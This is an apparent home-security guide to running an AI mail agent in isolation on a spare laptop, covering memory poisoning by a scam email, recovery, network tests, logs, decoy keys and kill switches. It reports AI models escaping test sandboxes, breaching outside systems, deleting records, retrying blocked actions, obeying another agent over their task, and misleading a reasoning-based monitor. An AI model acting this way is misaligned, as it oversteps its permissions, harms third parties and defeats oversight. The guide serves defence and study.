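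An agent's short-term memory lasts for one session, while its long-term memory is whatever it saves and reads later. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that agents retrieve saved entries without checking where they came from. A false note that an agent saves because of a malicious email can therefore outlast the session in which it read the email.

Suppose this happens to the mail agent:

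| Day | Event | State of the agent's notes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The owner saves the clean image | Empty |
| 3 | An email posing as a regular supplier persuades the agent to save new bank details and show them with every invoice | One harmful note |
| 4 | The agent condenses its notes into a list of preferences | The bank details now appear twice |
| 5 | The owner takes a snapshot before trying a new skill | The snapshot contains both entries |
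| 6 | The owner compares a summary with the original invoice and finds the wrong account number | Both entries are still there |

The day 5 snapshot is the obvious one to restore because it is the newest from before the discovery. The owner may also blame the new skill, since it was the last change. The restore finishes without an error, and the agent works normally until the next morning, when it reads its notes and shows the false bank details again.

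Studies of purpose-built attacks suggest that this is a realistic failure. *MemSecBench* (2026) tracked malicious memories through 24 combinations of agent, model and memory system. On average, the agent recalled the planted content in 76.1% of cases, and the intended harm followed in 50.3%. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) found that all five memory systems tested were susceptible, though the effects varied a lot. An ordinary scam email would presumably succeed less often.

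The date a problem is discovered is also poor evidence of when it began. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) studied planted memories that lie dormant and resurface over several later conversations. An assistant running GPT-5.5 saved them in up to 99.8% of attempts.

Deleting the bad note instead of restoring a snapshot is unreliable. In *MemSecBench*, attempts to remove the harmful memory and keep the good ones succeeded only 56.1% of the time, mostly because good memories disappeared too. In the example, deleting the day 3 note would leave the copy in the day 4 list. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a repair must also cover summaries derived from the bad entry, but it can cover only those that somebody has found. *Zombie Agents* (2026) found that summarising or shortening an agent's memory doesn't reliably remove a malicious instruction.

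Automatic scanners do badly with this kind of fault because a false account number looks just like a real one. *memorywire* (2026) tested a set of content detectors as a repair method, and they scored 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. Recording the origin of each entry worked best, although the developers of that method also wrote the benchmark.

### Rebuilding from day 0

The safest repair starts with the clean image and adds only what the owner has reviewed:

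1. Delete the container, empty `/srv/agent/work`, and load the day 0 image from the everyday computer. If the agent may have escaped its container, do a factory reset of the laptop first.
2. Install updates, because the image has every software flaw that it had on day 0.
3. Connect the accounts with new tokens and keys.
4. Write the agent's preferences in a new file by hand. The old notes can serve as a reminder, but keep only lines that the owner remembers giving. Leave out links, payment details and anything that the agent summarised.
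5. Take instructions, settings and scheduled tasks from the day 0 copies. Chen and colleagues count all of these as lasting state that can steer an agent, so checking the notes alone isn't enough.
6. Remove the malicious email from the mailbox that the agent reads. Otherwise, the agent may save the same note again on its first morning.
7. Run the agent on invented mail and read the notes it writes.

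The owner shouldn't ask the agent to review its old notes, since that would feed it the harmful instruction again.

A copy from day 2 would also be free of the instruction, and the dated folders on the everyday computer can show when the bank details first appeared. But the owner would have to be sure nothing else got in earlier. Going back to day 0 avoids that question but loses a few days of notes. After six months the loss would be larger, so it is worth making a new clean image after each scheduled wipe. The owner should build it from fresh software and the handwritten preferences, because saving the running system would preserve any fault already in it.

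### What no restore can undo

Restoring the laptop changes nothing outside it. As after any suspected break-in, the owner should first disconnect the laptop and use another computer to revoke the agent's tokens. The owner should then replace the key to the model and any password or key that was in the work folder or in mail the agent could read.

| What has happened | What the owner can do |
|---|---|
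| The agent sent messages | Tell the recipients which ones to ignore, and warn them about links or attachments |
| Private data leaked | Assume that the stranger will keep it; tell the bank about exposed payment details, and tell other people if the data was theirs |
| The agent bought something | Cancel with the seller, then ask the card issuer about anything the seller won't refund |
| The agent changed an online account | Check mail filters, recovery addresses, connected apps and invitations, and reverse the changes by hand; look for deleted items before they expire |

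The mail agent's read-only token rules out several of these, but the owner could still pay an invoice on day 4 to the account number in the summary. An owner who has done that should call the bank before doing anything with the laptop.

A restored agent may repeat an action. If it is returned to a point before it paid a bill, it has no record of the payment and may pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that the restored agent words its request slightly differently, so the outside service treats it as new. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues produced a double payment this way, and used a similar fault to make another agent forward mail without permission. An owner whose agent can send or buy things should check the sent mail and recent orders before restarting it, and tell the agent what it has already done.

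### Wiping quickly or keeping the evidence

Wiping the laptop removes an intruder's foothold, but it also erases the record of what the intruder did. Without that record, the owner may never learn which email started the trouble or which files left the laptop. A business that loses money every hour it is offline is under pressure to wipe quickly. A home user is under much less pressure, because once the laptop is off the network and the tokens no longer work, waiting a day means missing one summary.

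Restoring a snapshot or backup can also destroy evidence. BTRFS's developers point out that rolling back a whole system also rolls back its log files. At Railway, restoring an older volume backup deletes all the newer ones. Before restoring anything, the owner should save the day 6 state: the work folder, the output of `docker logs mail-agent`, and the proxy's log. If the everyday computer has to fetch these files over the network, the owner can unplug the router's internet connection first and leave the agent stopped.

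Evidence is easier to keep if exporting it is part of every run. In *AgentS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) ran agents 6,560 times on tasks in which they had planted risks. Each run used a fresh container, and at the end they exported the agent's results, a trace of its actions, and records from the services it had used. In 66% of the runs, the agent finished its task and also did something unsafe, so the export is needed even when the summary looks good.

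The saved evidence contains private mail and a working malicious instruction, so it should stay out of any folder that an agent reads. The owner can delete it once the accounts are in order. If money is missing or an employer's data was involved, the bank, the police or the employer may want the original disk. In that case, the owner can keep the laptop's old drive and fit a new one. On a Raspberry Pi, the owner only needs to put the old memory card in a labelled envelope and replace it.

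## Checking that the isolation works

A misconfigured router or container often gives no error message. The agent still fetches the mail and writes its summary, so the owner has no reason to suspect that it can also reach the file server. Anthropic and one of its partners overlooked such a fault from January 2026 until late July.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's evaluations

A misconfiguration left the internet on during Anthropic's security evaluations, in test environments built by an outside company, Irregular. A Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve secret information, under instructions that described a simulation with no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the connection was on, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models searched beyond the exercise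 and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In one incident, a model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and a fourth in September.

The company began looking only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. It started with about 141,000 transcripts of what models wrote and did, and found three incidents within about a day. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything.

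That search covered runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access, but missed a set of runs that turned out to have access too. The fourth incident came to light in August, while Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from work unrelated to security. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those in a second scan, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

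OpenAI reports that a misconfiguration at Irregular also gave its models internet access. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that outside experts blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. Anthropic likewise believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it also faults the models for disregarding or misreading evidence that the systems were real.

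One model spent much of its early run testing whether its internet access was real, and concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. The owner of the spare laptop therefore shouldn't ask the agent whether it is isolated. A few uneventful mornings are also weak evidence of isolation, because Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

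### What Anthropic changed

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company relied largely on the configuration of the environment before the incidents. It then paused its security evaluations and added software that monitors whether a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In later tests, it reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents.

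The company also moved its riskiest internal security tests to stronger isolation and has its own models search that isolation for weaknesses. A review of recent internal evaluations found several more misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. Even a company with a security team keeps finding such errors, so a home user will probably make one or two.

When partners test unreleased models with reduced safeguards, Anthropic now asks them to block internet access by default, except for the connection to the model, and to keep keys outside the environment. They should verify this configuration before every evaluation and monitor each run as it happens.

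Two of the company's other recommendations apply to the mail agent's standing instructions. Limits should be written as instructions, such as "use the network only for mail and the calendar", rather than as claims, such as "you have no internet access", because a false claim gives the model a reason to misread what it finds. The task should also be possible, because agents that can't complete a task often look for another way. In the fourth incident, the model tried eight times to abandon the exercise and couldn't. A login will eventually fail when a token expires, so the owner can tell the mail agent to write "could not fetch mail" and finish if any login fails.

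### Tests to run from inside

The laptop has two boundaries to test. The router's rules limit the whole laptop, while Docker's internal network and the proxy limit the container. Testing only from the container would miss a fault in the router's rules, because the container's own network would block the connection before it reached the router.

The owner starts with these commands on the laptop, outside the container and before the agent runs. The file server in this example is at 192.168.1.10.

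```
nc -zv -w 5 192.168.50.1 443         # router, agent's side
nc -zv -w 5 192.168.1.1 443          # router, home side
nc -zv -w 5 192.168.1.10 445         # file server
nc -zv -w 5 192.168.1.20 631         # printer
nc -6 -zv -w 5 ipv6.google.com 443   # an IPv6 address
```

Each command tries for up to five seconds to open a connection. The number at the end is the port. Some routers have their settings page on port 80, so the owner should test that port too, as well as the home's public address.

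The same file server and printer commands should succeed on the everyday computer. Without this comparison, the isolation test would pass even if the printer were just switched off.

Next, the owner needs a command line inside the container. The mail agent's own `docker run` command can provide one, with `--name isolation-test --rm -it --entrypoint sh` in place of `--name mail-agent`. This keeps all the agent's limits but doesn't start the agent. If the image lacks the program `curl`, the owner can replace `agent-image` with `curlimages/curl`. The tests are:

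```
curl -m 5 https://gmail.googleapis.com        # should get a reply
curl -m 5 https://example.com                 # proxy should refuse
curl -m 5 --noproxy '*' https://example.com   # should fail without the proxy
```

Any reply from Google is a success, even a page that reports an error, because it shows that the permitted route works.

| Forbidden destination | Expected result | Likely cause if it connects |
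|---|---|---|
| Router's settings page | Timeout | Rule 3 is missing, covers only one of the router's addresses, or comes after a rule that allows everything |
| File server | Timeout | Rule 4 is missing or comes after rule 5, or the laptop has joined the main Wi-Fi |
| Printer | Timeout | An old exception for printing, a guest network with local access turned on, or a second router that treats the home network as the internet |
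| IPv6 address | An immediate error, such as "Network is unreachable" | IPv6 is still on for the agent's network |
| Forbidden website, through the proxy | Error 403 | The allowlist is too broad, or Squid is using its original settings |
| Forbidden website, without the proxy | The name lookup or the connection fails | The container is on Docker's ordinary network, or the owner created `agent-net` without `--internal` |

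An owner who has deliberately kept IPv6 should expect the IPv6 test to connect, and should test the file server's IPv6 address instead.

"Connection refused" is harder to interpret than a timeout. Some firewalls send this reply when they block a connection, but a device also sends it when a packet gets through the firewall and reaches a port that no program is using. The router's log should show which happened, since it will list the attempt if a rule blocked it.

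### Looking for open ports from outside

In May 2026, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems and tried to get internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) reports that the attempt failed. Owners can use a port scan to find such mistakes before outsiders do.

The owner can use the free scanner `nmap` on the everyday computer:

```
nmap -Pn -p- 192.168.50.10
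```

This tries every TCP port on the laptop, which can take a long time because the router drops most of the attempts. If the owner has allowed remote login, port 22 should be the only open one. From any other device at home, no port should be open. An extra open port suggests that rule 6 is missing or that an exception covers the whole laptop instead of one service.

The same scan from the internet needs a connection outside the home, since a router may treat devices on its own network differently from outside ones. The owner can connect the everyday computer to a phone's mobile hotspot, turn off any VPN service, and scan the home's public address. The scan should find no open ports. Open ports usually come from a forgotten port-forwarding rule or UPnP. If the router's own internet address is in the range 100.64.0.0/10, the provider shares one public address among several customers. The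 owner should then skip the scan, because it would test the provider's equipment.

### A short test before every run

Isolation can stop working after it has been checked. A router update can restore an old setting, or the internet provider can replace the router. Irregular found that its own environments could change without anyone touching them. It had picked a company name that it believed was fictional, but the name matched a real website, and someone can register an unused name at any time. Irregular now recommends checking an environment again before each run.

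The spare laptop can do this automatically. The script below, which the morning timer runs in place of the agent, starts the agent only if the forbidden addresses stay out of reach:

```
#!/bin/sh
nc -z -w 3 gmail.googleapis.com 443 || { echo "Test not valid"; exit 1; }
for t in "192.168.50.1 443" "192.168.1.1 443" "192.168.1.10 445" "192.168.1.20 631"
do
  if nc -z -w 3 $t; then echo "Reached $t"; exit 1; fi
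done
docker start mail-agent
```

The second line tests a connection that should work. Without it, a laptop with no network or without `nc` installed would pass all the other tests. The router should reserve fixed addresses for the printer and the file server, because a printer whose address had changed would also seem unreachable.

The script doesn't include the tests of the container or of what is visible from outside. The owner should repeat those tests after any change to the router, Docker or the agent, and perhaps also at the scheduled wipe every couple of months.

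### What to record

CTech reported that Anthropic had real-time monitoring when the incidents happened, but that nobody had set it up for that situation because of a misunderstanding with a partner. The isolation tests can also test the logs. The attempt to reach the printer should appear in the router's log, and the attempt to reach example.com should appear in the proxy's log. If either entry is missing, logging is off or is recording the wrong thing.

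| Record | Where to find it | What should stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked connections | Router's firewall log, with logging turned on for rules 3, 4 and 6 | Any attempt to reach a device at home |
| Outbound requests | Proxy's log | A fifth domain name, or activity long after seven in the morning |
| Commands | The agent's own records and `docker logs mail-agent` | Commands unrelated to mail or the calendar |
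| Account activity | Security page of the mail account | New sign-ins, connected apps or forwarding filters |
| Spending | Model provider's usage page | A day that costs several times the usual amount |

Squid's log marks refused requests `TCP_DENIED` and permitted connections `TCP_TUNNEL`. Squid normally writes the entry for a connection only when the connection closes. The size it records is the amount of data the agent received, so a large upload doesn't stand out. If the router counts traffic for each device, its figures are better for spotting large uploads.

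Spending can reveal a stolen key even when nothing on the laptop looks wrong. A thief with the mail agent's key would use it from another computer, so neither the router nor the proxy would record its use. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used for publicly available models and ran up substantial charges.

Security evaluations are hard to monitor because, as Irregular points out, the models are supposed to attack things and the logs are full of suspicious activity. By contrast, a mail agent's proxy log should contain the same four names every morning, so the owner can check it in a minute and easily spot an unfamiliar one.

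The agent's explanation of its actions deserves less weight than the actions themselves. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the transcript of the most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it was shown the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it was shown only the actions and their results. A person who reads a plausible summary before looking at the log could be misled in the same way.

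### Keeping the logs where the agent can't change them

A log is weak evidence if the agent could have written it. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. The mail agent can edit its own records in `/work`, and a program that escaped the container and took over the laptop could edit the proxy's log too.

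The everyday computer should therefore fetch the proxy's log, just as it fetches the backups. This command, started shortly before seven, copies each entry as it appears:

```
ssh owner@192.168.50.10 'docker logs --follow --timestamps proxy 2>&1' > proxy-$(date +%F).log
```

Someone who takes over the laptop can stop the copying or send false entries from then on, but can't remove entries that have already been copied. If new entries suddenly stop arriving, that is suspicious in itself. The router's log is already stored off the laptop, but many home routers keep only recent entries and lose them at a restart, so it's worth saving that log once a week.

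The provider's records of account activity and spending are also beyond the agent's reach. The owner should view them on the everyday computer.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a key or password that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. It looks valuable but gives access to nothing, and any attempt to use it alerts the owner. The distinctive string in Anthropic's staff chat worked on the same principle.

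Canarytokens, a free service from the security company Thinkst, can issue a decoy key for Amazon's cloud, which is genuine but grants no useful permissions. When someone tries the key, Amazon records the attempt and the service emails the owner, usually with the address the attempt came from. The owner might save the key in the agent's work folder as `aws-credentials.txt` and not mention it in the agent's instructions. An agent doesn't need an Amazon key to summarise mail, so it has no legitimate reason to try this one.

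Amazon isn't among the four names that the spare laptop's proxy permits, so the proxy would refuse and log any attempt to use the key from inside the container. If an alert email arrives anyway, the key has probably left the container, either through a gap in the network rules or through a permitted service.

The daily copy of the work folder would also put the decoy on the everyday computer. Adding `--exclude aws-credentials.txt` to the `rsync` command prevents this. If the owner wants decoys elsewhere, each should be different, so that the alert shows which one leaked.

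Decoys miss many intruders. An intruder who wants invoices may never try a decoy key, and a careful one may recognise it as a trap. Alerts can also take several minutes to arrive. But unlike most monitoring, a decoy takes five minutes to set up and produces almost no false alarms.

### What a virtual machine hides

Stronger isolation can make monitoring harder, as companies found when their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic explains that the whole VM appears as a single process to programs on the host.

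An ordinary Docker container hides less from the host because the two share a kernel. On the laptop, `docker top mail-agent` lists the programs running inside the container, and a scanner on the host can read the shared folder. gVisor is in between because its substitute kernel handles most of what the agent's programs do.

Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do, and that nobody can contain what they can't see. This is a fair warning about activity that the mail agent's rules permit, such as searching old mail. It is too strong for connections that the rules forbid, because a firewall blocks a connection to the printer whether or not anyone is watching.

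An owner can install monitoring software inside a VM, but an agent that gains administrator rights there could switch the software off, so the records at the boundary matter more. The proxy and router can record the same traffic whether the agent runs in a container or a VM, and files the agent saves to a shared folder remain visible from the host.

### When to stop the agent

Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI missed several chances, the earliest in late May, to notice what its agents were doing before the Hugging Face attack. An odd log entry is easy to explain away, especially when the agent has been useful for weeks, so the owner should write down before a run starts what will end it.

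For the mail agent, any of these is a reason to stop at once and investigate afterwards:

- The decoy key sends an alert.
- The router blocks an attempt to reach a device at home, outside a test.
- The proxy refuses a domain that the owner can't explain.
- The mail account shows an unfamiliar sign-in, app or filter.
- The day's spending passes three times the usual amount.

Some of these will turn out to be harmless, such as a software update contacting a new domain. A false alarm means one missed summary, so the owner can be strict.

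An agent may try again after a dangerous action is blocked. When Anthropic replayed part of the Mythos 5 incident with software that refused dangerous actions, the model often tried similar ones again. Claude Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after a refusal. The owner can't know in advance how an agent will react, which is a good reason to end the run at the first unexplained refusal.

A time limit requires no judgement. If the summary normally takes three minutes, the laptop can automatically run `docker stop mail-agent` at a quarter past seven. The limit also stops an agent that is stuck in a loop and only wasting money.

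### Four ways to stop it

| Method | What it stops | What may continue | Effect on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the process with `docker stop mail-agent` | Everything inside the container | A program that has escaped; use of stolen tokens elsewhere | Keeps the work folder and the log, but loses the contents of `/tmp` |
| Turn off the agent's network at the router | All the laptop's traffic through the router | Changes to files on the laptop; use of stolen tokens elsewhere | Keeps everything, unless a program on the laptop deletes it |
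| Revoke the tokens | Access to the account from any computer | Programs on the laptop; access through other credentials | None on the laptop |
| Cut the power | Everything on the laptop | Use of stolen tokens elsewhere | Loses whatever was in memory, and may damage a file that was being saved |

Ending the process is enough to stop an agent that is stuck or has misunderstood its task. It's a poor choice against an intruder who may have escaped the container, because the command runs on the machine the intruder might control.

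The owner can turn off the network at the router without relying on the laptop, by disabling the agent's Wi-Fi name, disabling the socket its cable uses, or pulling out the cable. This also stops the agent, which can't work without its hosted model. A program with administrator rights could still look for an open Wi-Fi network nearby, so the owner should also turn off the laptop's Wi-Fi if it has a switch for that.

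Revoking tokens is the only one of the four that works against a copy on someone else's computer, but it may not take effect immediately everywhere. A Microsoft access token, for instance, can keep working until its one-hour lifetime ends. The owner should also revoke the key to the model.

Cutting the power is crude but needs no password or working software. Unplugging a laptop only switches it to its battery, so the owner has to hold down the power button. A timer may start the agent again when the laptop restarts, so it's safer to leave the network off until the owner has disabled the timer. The owner can turn off a rented server or block its traffic through the hosting company's website.

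The response to a suspected intrusion is to turn off the network and then revoke the tokens. Both steps are worth rehearsing once while nothing is wrong, because a rehearsal can reveal problems such as a forgotten router password.

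## How far such a setup can be trusted

Once the owner has built the barriers and tested them, trusting them rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Harm needs a path. The agent can damage something only through a file, a connection, a device or a person.
2. The setup closes every path except the ones the owner has named.
3. The named paths carry only harm that the owner can accept.
4. The barriers hold against this agent.

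If all four are true, the worst the agent can do is something the owner has already agreed to risk.

### Harm needs a path

This is close to true by definition, since a model produces only text and needs a tool to do anything with it. But a model can also act through people. The false bank details in the agent's summary didn't have to get past the router, because the owner would send the money from their own banking app. A firewall also can't restore a message that the summary leaves out.

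### The setup closes every other path

The router and the proxy both block any destination that their rules don't list. The owner therefore only has to list the good destinations, which is easy, rather than anticipate every bad one. The rules don't cover data that bypasses both devices, such as files carried on a memory stick.

Testing can reveal an open path but can't prove that there are none. The morning script tries four forbidden addresses, which won't include a file server that the family buys next year. Anthropic and Irregular had far more people to check, yet they ran tests for months without knowing that the internet was on. On the day of the full tests, the owner can be fairly confident that no path is open, but a little less so each month afterwards.

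### The named paths carry only acceptable harm

Every permission that makes an agent useful reopens a path through the isolation. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, compares a sandboxed agent to a prisoner behind impregnable walls whose front gate stands open all day for visitors and packages. Green explains that the walls still help because everything has to use the gate. But security then depends on watching what goes through it.

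| Agent | What it does for the owner | Worst harm through its named paths |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, with a model on the laptop | Summarises messages that the owner copies in | A misleading summary |
| Read-only mail and four permitted domains | Fetches the mail itself | Also old mail and reset links in an attacker's account at a permitted service |
| Mail and free browsing | Also checks opening hours, follows links and fills in forms | Also private mail sent to any website, and bookings or messages that affect strangers |

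Giving the offline agent read-only access to mail saves the owner from copying messages by hand every morning, a chore that would probably make them abandon the experiment within a week. Letting it also browse freely saves them only an occasional task, such as looking up a café. This second step adds much more risk for much less benefit, so most people should stop at read-only mail.

An owner who wants both abilities can run two agents, one that reads mail but can't browse and one that browses but can't read mail. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, a page of advice for developers, recommends separate environments for workloads that must not share data. The two agents also need separate work folders. Otherwise, text on a web page could cause the browsing agent to save a note with instructions that the mail agent later follows.

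The leak from Claude Cowork showed that a list of allowed domains doesn't limit what the agent does at each one. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) calls a limit on the agent's actions "bounded authority" and uses the gym booking as its example. The agent had permission to use the booking system, but the permission didn't specify whose reservation it could change. Google enforces such a limit through the mail agent's read-only token. If a gym offers only a full login, the agent's owner should leave the gym off the list, because people can accept a risk to their own mail but can't accept one on behalf of whoever is first on the waiting list.

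### The barriers hold against this agent

In 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment through the only service they were allowed to use and reached systems at another company, Hugging Face. This incident is the best-known reason to doubt the fourth premise, but those models were very different from an agent that summarises mail.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of attack skills in which the models ran with reduced safeguards. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the agents rarely gave up even when a task looked impossible. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same test can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT.

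That figure may not apply to the spare laptop. OpenClaw runs a model with its own software and instructions, so an owner who connects it to an OpenAI model gets the model's training but presumably not everything that ChatGPT adds.

Instructions seem to matter a good deal. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help them finish. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that the test had more than 1,700 scenarios and left out the safeguards that Anthropic's products add. According to the report, the newest models used what they found outside without good reason to think it was allowed in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 25.8%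 for the older Mythos 5.

Attempts to reach outside fell by 68% to 96% when the instructions described the sandbox, stated its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked a permission. Anthropic cautions that these rates don't predict risk in ordinary use, since the scenarios were designed to tempt the models, and that instructions don't replace correct settings and security updates. Still, they take a minute to write. For the mail agent, they might be:

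```
You run in a Docker container on a laptop set aside for you.
Use only the mail service, the calendar service and the folder /work.
If you need anything else, stop and say so in the summary.
Do not look for another way.
```

### Bad security or a limit of sandboxes?

Security specialists and AI researchers disagree about what the Hugging Face incident shows. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, considers it an ordinary failure of security design and operations. Engineers who build sandboxes for hostile code, such as those in web browsers, assume that the sandbox will eventually fail, so they put further barriers and monitoring behind it. Horatau argues that OpenAI instead trusted an environment it only believed was isolated. In his view, nearly everything OpenAI attributes to the model's ability came from the combination of the model and its weakly secured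 environment.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed warnings, including forbidden internet access that an internal team saw in late May. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitors it used on much of its other work weren't running on these tests. The Stack, a technology news site, says OpenAI's engineers reinforced the sandbox while nobody paid enough attention to "a vulnerable bridge" across its perimeter.

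OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But the company used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so this incident is an easier test for them than a new one would be.

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports the views of three outside experts and an OpenAI employee. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit nuclear plants, objects that the environment was never truly sealed, since the models could connect to a service outside it. Nuclear plants often have no physical connection to the internet. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wonders what to expect of much more powerful models if this one could not be contained. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network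 wants stronger containment but thinks that even best practice may not be enough. The OpenAI employee, who is unnamed, told Booth that the company always tries to fix the gaps its models find, but nobody can guard against everything a creative AI might do.

In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), a model skilled at attacks got out of an ordinary virtual machine, which supports Hobbhahn and Wildeford. The same test also gives the other side some support, because the model crashed the computer when it attacked Amazon's Firecracker but didn't get out. The tester thought it might have succeeded with more time.

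### Green's three arguments

Green tries to judge the dispute fairly, and he sides with the security specialists on the AI companies' record. He argues that the companies have contained their models so badly that nobody can yet tell whether the models or the infrastructure is the problem. He doubts that OpenAI had a security team with clear authority to overrule its researchers.

An engineer on OpenAI's agent security team, whom Green quotes at length, gives the best reply to the claim that containment hasn't been tried properly. Thousands of researchers build and change the test environments, and any change can break an assumption the security depends on. In the engineer's view, a company may therefore never have everything configured properly at once. SANS, an organisation that trains security staff, is more hopeful. It maintains that layers of defence still work, but must now hold everywhere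 at the same time because agents can attack many points at once.

Green's next argument supports those who doubt sandboxes. Useful agents need information from outside, so the sandbox can't be completely closed, and they produce far too much traffic for people to read. A company therefore needs a second model to monitor the first, probably a cheaper and less capable one. The company then has to trust a model again, which the sandbox was supposed to make unnecessary.

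The security side can answer that much of the guarding takes no judgement. A router can drop packets without any analysis of what they mean, and Google's server rejects any request to send mail with a read-only token, whatever the reason given. This argument is strong for an agent that needs access to four domain names, but weak for a laboratory whose agents may need hundreds of tools. It also doesn't help with a harmful request that looks just like a permitted one.

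Green is worried by agents' tendency to obey whoever manages to put text in front of them, which he thinks both camps neglect. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent paused because it recognised that an action was outside its task, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Green expects someone to exploit this with a worm, a message that hijacks one agent and makes it pass the message to the next. OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will spread such messages, although Green knew of none in circulation in September. He ends by imagining a swarm of agents that never leave their sandboxes but obey people with no right to give them orders.

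The mail agent on the spare laptop could receive a worm by email. With a read-only token, the agent couldn't send copies from the owner's account. If a separate program downloaded the mail, the agent would have no route to a mail service.

Horatau better explains what happened in 2026, when warnings went unanswered and monitors were off. But the incident doesn't show whether a well-built environment would contain later models, because the barriers were poor and the models' safeguards were reduced at the same time.

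### Home-made parts and long-tested ones

Anthropic found that across its own products, standard hypervisors, system-call filters and container software held, while the parts its engineers had built around them failed. It advises, "Be wary of custom components".

The observation comes from one company, Anthropic, which published it in May, three months before Trail of Bits reported on virtual machines. Attackers go for the easiest target, so a standard part may look strong partly because a weaker one beside it failed first. The service that failed at OpenAI was a third-party product. It was meant to supply software packages, but OpenAI was relying on it as part of a barrier. Age and popularity are therefore not enough. The owner should ask whether people have spent years attacking a part in the role it will have on the laptop, as they have with Squid.

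The mail agent's setup includes some home-made parts, and they aren't equally risky:

- The morning test script reads nothing that a stranger wrote. If it has a bug, the agent may fail to start, or may start without a valid test, but the router and proxy still apply their rules.
- The program that downloads the day's mail is much more delicate, because it holds the token and handles strangers' messages outside the container. It should do as little as possible. Google's own software library can make the requests, and the program can save the plain text and ignore attachments. It should name the files by number, since a file name taken from a subject line could contain characters that make the program write to the wrong folder.
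- A home-made proxy isn't worth attempting when Squid is free.
- Settings are home-made even when the software isn't. A long-tested firewall with a rule in the wrong place will reliably let the wrong traffic through.

An owner who can't write or check the download program can use the forwarding filter instead, which needs no code.

### A person at home and a laboratory

Much of the disagreement about sandboxes fades once it is clear who is using one.

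| | Person testing a released model | Laboratory testing an unreleased model for attack skills |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | On | Reduced, to measure what the model can do |
| Task | Summarise mail | Break into software |
| Main source of harm | An instruction hidden in an email, or a mistake | The model's own search for a way to succeed |
| Scale | A few minutes a day | Many long runs at once |
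| Who can stop it | The owner | Possibly several teams |

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* identifies prompt injection through material the agent reads as the primary threat for ordinary programming agents. The same is surely true of a mail agent.

The existing setup is enough against that threat: a wiped laptop, a container without administrator rights, router rules that keep the laptop away from other devices, a proxy with a short list of allowed addresses, a read-only token, and copies that another computer fetches. An agent that escaped the container would find a nearly empty laptop, and the router would still separate it from the file server. However, the proxy's list would no longer restrict its traffic, so the credentials on the laptop should be few and easy to revoke. OpenAI similarly advises developers to use isolated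 computing, such as a virtual machine, and to allow outbound traffic only to approved addresses.

The same parts are not enough for the laboratory. Its model is good at finding flaws, has been told to look for them and may have hours to do it. In an ordinary container, the model can still reach the host's kernel. It can also attack the proxy and every permitted service, and a failure in any of them may give it access to the internet. Rapid7, a security company, says a laboratory also needs other controls, including tightly limited credentials, monitoring while the agent runs and a fast way to contain it. It adds that the environment should match the capability of the system under test.

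OpenAI's new rules require more than one person could do alone on a spare laptop. The company is building its network so that one compromised part does not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all training and evaluation that uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

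A person at home can end up in the same position as the laboratory without noticing, either by downloading a model whose safeguards have been removed or by asking the agent to probe the home network for weaknesses, which makes attack its task. An owner who wants to try either should at least disconnect the laptop from every network first, which rules out models that run on someone else's servers.

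### Keeping the barriers in repair

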